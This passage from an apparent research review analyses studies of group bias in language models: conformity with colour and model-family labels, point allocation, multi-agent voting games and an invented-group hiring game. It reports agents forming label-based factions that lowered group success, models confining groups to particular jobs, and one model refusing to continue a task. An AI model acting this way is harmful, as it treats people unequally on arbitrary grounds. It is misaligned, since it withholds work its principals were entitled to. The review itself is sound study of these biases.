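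Reasoning could weaken the label effect because the model may identify the label as irrelevant, or because it may work out the answer itself and rely less on other answers. The lower baseline suggests that the second happened at least some of the time, since the baseline condition had no labels to ignore.

### Why colours had the largest effect

The gap for AI and human labels was less than half the gap for colours, and their 95% intervals do not overlap. The model-family gap was also smaller than the colour gap, though those intervals overlap. Lee had expected the gap for invented labels to be a lower bound for real ones. Since colours carry no learned attitudes, the colour gap is consistent with a group schema, but this does not explain why the schema would have a weaker effect when the groups are real.

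One possibility is that the model relies on shared group membership when a label, such as Green or Blue, gives it no other information about the participants. When the labels are human or GPT model, it can also consider how reliable such participants tend to be. If this is right, the effect of sharing a label should shrink whenever the label also carries relevant information about its members.

Another experiment in the study can be used to test this. Soffer and colleagues replaced the groups with safety credentials. One version described the seven participants as safety-aligned or unaligned, and the other described them as safety-audited or unaudited. They also varied the model's own credential in a crossed design. The table averages the two versions.

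| The model's own credential | Majority with the credential | Majority without it |
|---|---|---|
| Has it | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Not stated | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| Lacks it | 18.9% | 11.8% |

Models with the credential followed their own group 20.6 points more than the other group, while models without it followed their own group 7.1 points less. Averaging these differences gives a same-label bonus of about 7 points, compared with 12 for colours. The general preference for participants with the credential was 14 points, about twice the same-label bonus.

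As this explanation predicts, the bonus was smaller when the label gave the models another reason to trust or distrust the majority. It did not disappear, which suggests that the models still gave some weight to a shared label in itself. The comparison is imperfect because a post-trained model may not accept the statement that it is an "unaligned system", and ignoring the statement would also make the bonus smaller.

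### Loyalty to the group or a pattern in the list

The label may affect the model's answer through pattern completion, which has little to do with trust. The prompt is a list of participants, labels and letters that ends with the model's turn. If every Green has answered C and the model is a Blue, it may answer something else because the list suggests that each colour has its own letter.

The trials with an ally give this explanation some support. In these trials, the fourth participant on the list gives the correct answer and the other six give the same wrong one. In people, Asch found that a single ally reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. The effect on the models depended on the ally's label:

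| Colours | No ally | Correct ally from the majority's group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group majority | 16.4% | 16.9% | 22.5% |
| Out-group majority | 4.2% | 5.4% | 2.2% |

When a Green gave the correct answer and six Blues gave the wrong one, Blue models followed the Blues more often than when nobody had given the correct answer. Soffer and colleagues call this non-rational, and it is as a way of judging evidence, but it makes sense as pattern completion. If six Blues answer C and one Green answers B, the group label predicts the answer exactly, so a Blue model completing the pattern would answer C. If the colours are swapped, it would answer B. When the one correct answer came from a member of the majority's own group, there was no such pattern, and that answer made no significant difference.

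Group loyalty could produce the same results if a dissenting Green makes a Blue model's own group more salient. Soffer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model identifies with its group or merely associates a label with an expected answer. A study could test this by leaving out the model's own label but keeping the colours in the list, or by giving the majority's answer in a sentence instead of seven labelled lines.

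Word repetition is a less likely explanation. The group statement in the system prompt names the model's own colour twice and the other colour once, so a model that favours repeated words might follow its own group a little more. But repetition would not explain why the model follows the other group less than it follows participants with no label, and this reduction is most of the effect.

The models may also have recognised the experiment. Asch's study is widely covered in textbooks, the version with groups has been in print since 1990, and colour teams are a strong hint that the groups are experimental. Soffer and colleagues did not ask the models to identify the task.

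### The exception for humans

Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations for why the models did not discount human majorities. Developers train models to take human input seriously, which might cancel the usual discount. Alternatively, the models may already treat the unlabelled participants in the baseline as human, so the label "human" would add no information.

The second explanation is plausible because the system prompt describes a study and the list refers to "participants", both of which usually imply people. It explains why the rate for human majorities is close to the baseline, but not why the gap between AI and human majorities, which doesn't depend on the baseline, is only 5.6 points, compared with 12.2 for colours. If the models assume that unlabelled participants are human, the 13.3% baseline isn't neutral for the AI and human labels, so the gap is the safer measure for comparing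 types of label.

Trained deference to humans could explain the smaller gap. If sharing a label is worth 12.2 points whatever the label is, a gap of 5.6 would mean that the models favor human answers over AI answers by 6.6 points. By the same calculation, they would favor answers from GPT models over those from their own family by 2.7 points, which could reflect the GPT models' reputation.

But the credential experiment suggests that the same-label bonus is smaller, about 7 points, when the label has some meaning. If that figure applies to AI and human labels, the models defer to humans by only about 1 point. We can't tell from the study which figure is right for these labels, because no model was told that it was human.

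Other results also count against strong deference. Soffer and colleagues note that a model trained to agree with people should follow human majorities most closely, but these models followed AI majorities more. To explain these results, the deference would have to be strong enough to cancel the discount for an out-group but too weak to make human answers more persuasive than those of unlabelled participants. A comparison with base models, which have not been trained to agree with people, would help, but all twelve models were post-trained.

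### Dividing points between agents and humans

The human exception also appears in a task much closer to Tajfel's. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 64 copies of GPT-4o-mini choose columns from payment matrices for two recipients. In one condition, they randomly split the agents into two equal groups. In the second, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them in the prompt that everyone in the other group was human.

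Each matrix has thirteen columns. Lower-numbered columns favour the first recipient, and column 7 splits the points evenly. When the two recipients come from different groups, the first is always the in-group member. For each point the in-group member gains, the other recipient generally loses about two points, one point or half a point, depending on which of the three matrices is used. As a control, the agents also divided points between two members of the same group.

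| Cost to the other recipient per point gained | Arbitrary groups: one from each | Arbitrary groups: both in-group | Agents and humans: one from each | Agents and humans: both in-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About two points | 4.67 | 6.78 | 6.73 | 6.70 |
| One point | 4.17 | 6.84 | 6.72 | 6.91 |
| About half a point | 2.84 | 6.78 | 6.95 | 7.05 |

With arbitrary groups, the agents favoured their own group in all three matrices, and more so when the other recipient lost less as a result. On the one-point matrix, column 4 gives the in-group member 15 and the other recipient 9, while column 7 gives each of them 12.

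The half-point matrix exaggerates the bias because its extreme columns also have the highest totals. Column 1 gives 19 and −14, while column 7 gives −2 to both. An agent that wanted the largest total could choose either end, and would need only a slight preference for its own group to choose column 1. The two-point matrix is better evidence because the agents gave up joint profit to put their own group ahead. Their average choice was between columns 4 and 5, where the in-group member gains 4 to 6 points and the other recipient loses 5 to 9.

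When the other group was human, the favouritism disappeared. All the averages were close to column 7, and none of the differences was significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini has a general tendency to favour its own group and a separate norm about humans that suppresses it.

Their prompts weaken this conclusion. Each agent's profile describes it as a boarding middle-school student with a name, an age and hobbies. A model playing a schoolchild may treat humans fairly because it regards them as the same kind of being rather than as an out-group. The study also used no meaningful label other than "human", such as a second school, so it cannot show whether the bias disappeared because the group was human or because its label meant something.

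The prompt also tells each agent that its own final outcome depends on how others allocate points to it. The agents kept nothing from their own allocations, but they could expect favours in return, so reciprocity within the group may explain some of the favouritism. In the arbitrary condition, the agents favoured their own group more over repeated trials, so the averages reflect the effect of earlier trials as well as the label. Allocators also gave up nothing by giving points to others, and Chen found that a label alone was worth only about 2 points out of 10 when they had to give something up.

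In both studies, arbitrary groups produced a larger bias than the division between AI and humans. Soffer's models still followed AI majorities more than human ones, whereas GPT-4o-mini divided points evenly. This difference may come from the models themselves or from the task, since taking points from a person looks more unfair than disbelieving seven people.

### Family names and colours in cooperation games

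Soffer and colleagues always told models their true family, so they could not separate the effect of the name from any effect of actual membership. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, separated the two effects by giving some models false names.

Groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five open model families played two games. In Leader Election, the agents vote each round until one candidate has at least 75% of the votes. In Exclusion, they vote to remove one agent at a time until only a few remain. Every round, each agent also sends a message, together with its vote, to two others of its choice. The group succeeds or fails together, and the instructions never mention forming alliances.

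Depending on the condition, the agents see no family names, their true family names, or family names shuffled so that every agent has a false one. In another version, colours such as teal and coral replace the names.

To detect factions, Del Giudice and colleagues recorded how often an agent's next vote matched the vote of an agent that had just contacted it. If agent 3 contacts agent 7 four times and agent 7 then votes the same way as agent 3 three times, that link has a strength of 0.75. One measure compared the average strength of links between agents with the same label and agents with different labels. For another, they used an algorithm to sort the agents into clusters that often agreed, then scored how well the clusters matched the labels. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score near 0 is no better than chance. The table shows this second measure for groups of nine, with three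 agents from each family.

| What the agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True families | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True family names | True families | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | Names shown | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled family names | True families | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| One colour per family | True families | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Shuffled colours | Colours shown | 0.28 | 0.95 |
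| Shuffled colours | True families | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The agents formed factions according to the labels they saw. A Qwen model labeled Nemotron tended to vote with the other agents labeled Nemotron rather than with the other Qwen models. The same pattern appeared in the larger groups and did not depend on one family having a majority.

Colours divided the agents about as much as family names did, though the result varied by game. With shuffled labels and equal-sized families, colours scored slightly lower than names in Leader Election at all three group sizes. In Exclusion they scored clearly higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.58 for twelve agents and 0.84 compared with 0.59 for twenty-five. The agents evidently didn't need any reputation that a name like Qwen might carry to form factions.

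### Ruling out recognisable writing style

Agents that exchange messages might recognise their own family by its style. The results with shuffled labels already count against this, because if agents did recognise their family, the factions should have followed the true families. Del Giudice and colleagues also tested it directly by measuring the probability each model assigned to the other agents' messages, assuming that a model assigns higher probability to its own family's style.

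There was a slight difference of this kind, at most 0.07 nats per character (a nat is a unit of log-probability). It depended on the models' true families, whatever labels the agents saw, so the models' styles do differ a little, but the voting did not reflect this difference.

They then measured how probable each agent found another agent's vote, just before choosing its own. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS in the twelve-agent Leader Election with equal-sized families, votes from its own family had an advantage of 0.10 without labels and 0.23 with true names. Under shuffled names, the advantage was 0.16 for agents with the same displayed name and 0.06 for agents from the same true family. The effect was less consistent in Exclusion, where GPT-OSS gave its own family no advantage when the names were true.

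The models also often failed to identify their own family. In a separate test with no label in the prompt, they named it correctly in 35% of answers. With a false label, they repeated the false name in 78% and gave the true name in 11%. A family name refers to a real group, but these models apparently treated it much like an assigned colour. This may be why family labels had effects closer to those of colours than AI and human labels did in Soffer's experiment, although the two studies used different models.

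### Favouritism or a way to coordinate

Del Giudice and colleagues stress that nothing in the games rewards an agent for siding with its label. But the agents do have to agree on a vote, and a visible label is a convenient way to decide whom to agree with. In Exclusion, the researchers also set the winning number of survivors to the size of the smallest family, so an agent trying to stay in the game could reasonably treat its label group as a ready-made team of survivors.

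In one excerpt from a Leader Election with shuffled names, an agent called Gemma urges others to join "a unified GPT front" against a coalition led by Qwens. The agent is using the labels to build a majority rather than to favour its own label. This is only one example, but it shows that groups can split along labels without every agent preferring its own group.

Coordination doesn't explain everything either, because labels made it harder for the whole group to agree. With twelve agents, true family names raised the average length of a Leader Election from 7.2 rounds to 10.5 and lowered the success rate from 99% to 86%. In Exclusion, the success rate fell from 82.5% to 50%. When groups of nine had to elect a leader to answer a difficult science question, they answered correctly 75% of the time with labels and 82% without. The study reports these effects only for family names, so it is unknown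 whether colours do as much harm.

It is also unclear whether the unlabelled groups had no factions or had factions that didn't follow model family. The researchers compared the groups' clusters only with the agents' true families, but agents can form alliances for other reasons, such as who happened to contact whom first.

### No direct test of human identities

None of these experiments assigned a model a political party, nationality or religion. Two searches of recent preprints found no study that tested both human identities and arbitrary labels on the same task with the same models, though one may exist elsewhere.

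The studies by Leng and Yuan, Lei et al., and Hou et al. come closest to comparing arbitrary labels with real identities, but each lacks either specific real identities or arbitrary labels.

Soffer's task could fill this gap, because logic puzzles have nothing to do with politics and so give the model no party views to imitate. Researchers could replace "Group Blue" with "Democrat" and "Group Green" with "Republican", assign the model to each party in turn, and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. The same-label gap should exceed the 12 points for colours if Lee is right about the lower bound, and be smaller if a label matters most when it carries no other information.

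Human identities would need more care than colours because, unlike the Blue and Green labels, they can overlap. Hou and colleagues point out that people often belong to several groups at once. Korean Americans, for example, may also identify as Asian. Similarly, a persona and a peer with different nationalities might share a religion or a race. The prompts would have to state or rule out these overlaps, or the model could treat a peer meant to be an outsider as a member of its own group.

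## Biases about invented groups that grow from experience

Chen used scripted histories to show that a model can pick up favouritism from the behaviour of others. A model can also develop a bias from its own successes and failures, without seeing that bias in anyone else. Wu, Liu and colleagues found this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), using a hiring game where the groups do not differ and the model belongs to none of them. They presented the study in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

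### How equal groups come to look unequal

The idea comes from research on people. Someone who keeps choosing what worked before gets a reliable reward but learns nothing about the alternatives. Bai et al. (2022) argue in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes* that this alone can produce false beliefs about groups. They contrast their account with the minimal group paradigm because theirs does not require anyone to belong to a group or want that group to look good.

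They simulated a decision-maker who asks a member of one of four groups for help in each of 40 rounds. Members of every group help 90% of the time, but the decision-maker doesn't know this and at first considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. In each round it draws a random guess at each group's rate from its current beliefs, then picks the group with the highest guess. This method, Thompson sampling, is a standard way to balance trying new options against using ones that have worked. After s successes and f failures with a group, the decision-maker estimates that group's rate as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

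Suppose the decision-maker happens to ask a Tufa first, and Tufas keep helping. This run of successes is invented, but the other figures follow from the method:

| Successes with Tufas so far | Estimated rate for Tufas | Estimated rate for each other group | Chance of asking a Tufa next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 57% |
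| 9 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 77% |

If the fourth Tufa refuses to help, the estimate for Tufas drops to 0.67 and the chance of asking another Tufa drops to 36%, which is still higher than the 21% chance for each of the other groups. By the end, the decision-maker is roughly right about Tufas but badly wrong about the other groups. It has little opportunity to correct this because it rarely asks their members.

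When Bai et al. made the simulated decision-maker pick groups at random, it learned more accurate rates for all four groups. The error therefore comes from choosing whom to learn about. Two online experiments with 2,404 adults reproduced the effect.

### Forty hires in Toma City

Wu and colleagues adapted a hiring game that Bai, Griffiths and Fiske developed for human participants in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*. The model plays a consultant to the mayor of a fictional town and fills 40 vacancies. Each vacancy has four applicants, one from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model gets no other information about them. The 20 occupations fall into four types, those that people associate with competence, with warmth, with both (such as doctors) or with neither (such as janitors).

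After each hire, the model learns whether it earned a point. Every hire has a 90% chance of success, so any way of choosing earns 36 points on average. Always hiring Tufas as doctors therefore doesn't lower the model's expected score, but it keeps applicants from other groups out of that job.

The preprint covers 16 models from six developers, all from 2025 or earlier, with 30 games for each model and type of prompt. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the published version covers 15 models and that OpenAI's o3 still produced the most unequal assignments.

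The main measure is the stratification index (SI), which shows how narrowly the model confines each group to particular types of job. If p is the share of a group's hires that fall in each type, then

SI = 2 − average over groups of H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p

H is the entropy of the shares, which has a maximum of 2 when a group's hires are spread evenly over the four types. A group therefore contributes 2 to the average if all its hires are in one type, 1 if they are split equally between two types, and 0 if they are spread evenly over all four. Wu and colleagues then average the index over games.

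| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning first | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice scores above zero because a group with about ten hires rarely has them spread exactly evenly across the types of job. A group would contribute about 0.84 to the score if 77% of its hires were in one type of job and the rest were spread evenly. A contribution of 1.39 would correspond to about 90% in one type, and 1.83 to about 98%.

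The index ignores how often the model hires each group, which makes high scores ambiguous. A group hired only once counts as completely confined to one type of job. A model that hired 37 Tufas, spread evenly over the four types, and one member of each other group would score about 1.5. That would be very unequal treatment, but it would not mean that the model matched particular groups to particular jobs, such as doctor or janitor.

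### Stronger models stratify more

Newer and larger models stratified more in every model family that Wu and colleagues compared. When both models answered directly, Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times Claude 3 Haiku's, so Haiku's must have been at most about 0.22, which is no higher than random choice would produce. Newer models generally do better than older ones on benchmarks that ask single questions about existing stereotypes, such as BBQ, so those benchmarks would not have predicted this result.

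Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past outcomes. This may explain why a stronger model responds to Tufas' past success as doctors, but not why it avoids the other groups, since precise inference would also account for how little it has tried them. A more limited reading is that stronger models make more use of the record they are given. This mostly fits Chen's results on longer histories, except those for GPT-6 Astra.

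### Were the associations there from the start?

Tufa and Weki are invented names, but a model could still associate one of them more strongly with being a doctor. In one of two checks for this, Wu and colleagues measured how much each group's jobs varied between games. If fixed associations had determined the assignments, the same group would have got similar jobs every time. The variation averaged 0.52 for the models, slightly above the 0.47 for humans.

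Wu and colleagues also gave several models a single vacancy in a fresh conversation, 20 times for each occupation, and calculated the index over all 400 hires. It ranged from 0.026 to 0.234. They conclude that the models had no prior associations, because all these scores are below 0.25, the score for random choice in games of 40 hires. But chance differences shrink as the number of hires grows, and with 400 hires shared equally among the groups, random choice would score only about 0.02.

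By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4 (0.234), Qwen 2.5 72B (0.190) and Llama 4 Maverick (0.142) may have started with some association between names and jobs when they answered directly. A model that rarely picked one of the groups could also reach such scores by chance. Claude Sonnet 4 is the most doubtful case because its assignments also varied least between games, at 0.30, compared with at least 0.45 for every other model. Part of its very high index in the main experiment may therefore come from the names. This is much less likely for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored about 0.04 on the single vacancies and varied by 0.60 between games.

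### What reduced the stratification

Asking models to reason before each choice usually lowered the index, but the drop was often not statistically significant. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, had no significant effect on three of the four models tested. It lowered Qwen's index to 0.91, still above the human level.

Reducing the success rate from 90% to 10% had a larger effect, as expected if early successes stop a model from exploring. At 10%, GPT-4o answering directly and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning first both stratified less than random choice. Llama 4 Maverick still had an index of 1.23 when it answered directly, although about nine in ten of its hires failed, so it can't mainly have been repeating what worked. It may have been continuing the pattern of its own earlier choices, as Chen's models did when they were given only their own past allocations.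 With reasoning, Maverick's index was 0.31.

The 10% rate is unrealistic for most jobs, so Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o what share of the population could succeed in each occupation and used its answers, which ranged from 6% to 87%. GPT-4o's index rose again, to 0.82 when the model answered directly and 0.60 when it used reasoning.

Another test replaced the jobs with Canadian cities and the invented groups with refugees from four small indigenous peoples, the Taz, Udi, Ket and Tofa. These are real identities, but few people have written about them, and the models' assignments again varied between runs. Adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by only 0.42, so the models were not just distracted by extra details. They relied less on ethnicity when they had more relevant information, though Gemini and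 Claude still scored around 0.6.

Wu and colleagues also tried four changes to the instructions. Three appealed to fairness by asking the model to be fair, listing equality among its values, or describing a town that values diversity. These helped in some cases, but much less than the fourth. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to continue when the instructions listed equality among its values.

The fourth change was to promise a bonus for variety. For each hire, the bonus was 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of people from the same group already hired for that type of job. With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini stratified less than random choice would, and less than people given the same bonus.

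Wu and colleagues describe the bonus as a reward for exploration, but it also makes spreading hires evenly across groups the best strategy. Over ten vacancies of one type, always hiring the same group earns about 2.9 bonus points, while rotating through the groups earns about 6.7. A model can follow that incentive without forming a more accurate view of the groups. When Wu and colleagues made the groups really differ, with each suited to one type of job, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires.

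### An attitude without membership

The model in the hiring game is neither a Tufa nor a Weki, so it can prefer Tufas as doctors, but it can't favour its own group. The result therefore doesn't support a group schema. The preference also forms during the game, so it need not be an association learned in training. The model may have learned in training only to treat a group's name as useful evidence about its members.

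The prompt partly encourages this, because it introduces the applicants only by their ancestral villages and says that "jobs may require different kinds of skills". A model could reasonably conclude that the game is about finding out which village suits which job.

It is also unclear whether the models form opinions of the groups. After playing the game, people rated some groups as more competent or more caring than others. The experiments on models measured only who got which job. A model could keep hiring Tufas as doctors because it had done so before and still say, if asked, that a Weki would probably do just as well.

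The usual controls for arbitrary labels easily miss these biases. If Tufas become the doctors in one game and Wekis do in the next, averaging over 30 games makes the groups look equal even if every game was heavily stratified. Swapping the names also cancels the bias. A researcher has to measure inequality within each game before averaging, as the stratification index does.

Exploration could also strengthen in-group favouritism that began for another reason. When Bai et al. gave their simulated decision-maker an initial preference for one group, it settled on that group faster. A shared label might act as such a preference. If a Kappa agent could choose its partners and started with Kappas, it would have good experiences with Kappas and few experiences of any kind with Tilons. Lee's simulation could not test this because it paired agents at random.

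### Discrimination in a simulated population

Caticha and colleagues studied what happens when many learning agents interact. Each agent is a simple mathematical model with a set of opinions and an estimate of how far it can trust each of the others. At each step, one agent hears another's yes-or-no opinion on an issue. If they agree, the listener's trust in the speaker increases. The listener also shifts its opinion towards the speaker's if it trusts the speaker, and away from the speaker's if it distrusts the speaker.

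The researchers randomly gave each agent an arbitrary label, A or B, and made a fraction of the agents biased. A biased agent adds an amount b to its perceived agreement with a speaker who shares its label and subtracts b for one who does not. Simulations of 100 agents ended in one of four states:

| Bias | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Close to zero, or in very few agents | Two hostile camps that have nothing to do with the labels |
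| For the own label, in most agents | Trust and opinions both follow the labels |
| For the own label, with many unbiased agents | Trust follows the labels, but opinions do not |
| Against the own label, in enough agents | Agents distrust their own group, and no stable camps form |

Discrimination emerges in Caticha's population of agents only because the researchers gave individual agents a bias. In the hiring game, experience alone was enough to produce it. One important difference is that Caticha's unbiased agents learn about each individual separately and never use the label. In the hiring game, every applicant is a stranger, so the model can learn from past hires only by generalising from one Tufa to the next. Chen's tests with labelled strangers showed that language models do generalise this way when they have information about both individuals and labels.

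Caticha and colleagues also tested whether a language model updates its opinions and trust as their equations predict. The change was in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 opinion measurements and 86.0% of 712 trust measurements. But neither experiment gave the model or anyone else a group label, so the results are not evidence that language models have the bias found in the simulation. Caticha and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether populations of language model agents reach the same four states.
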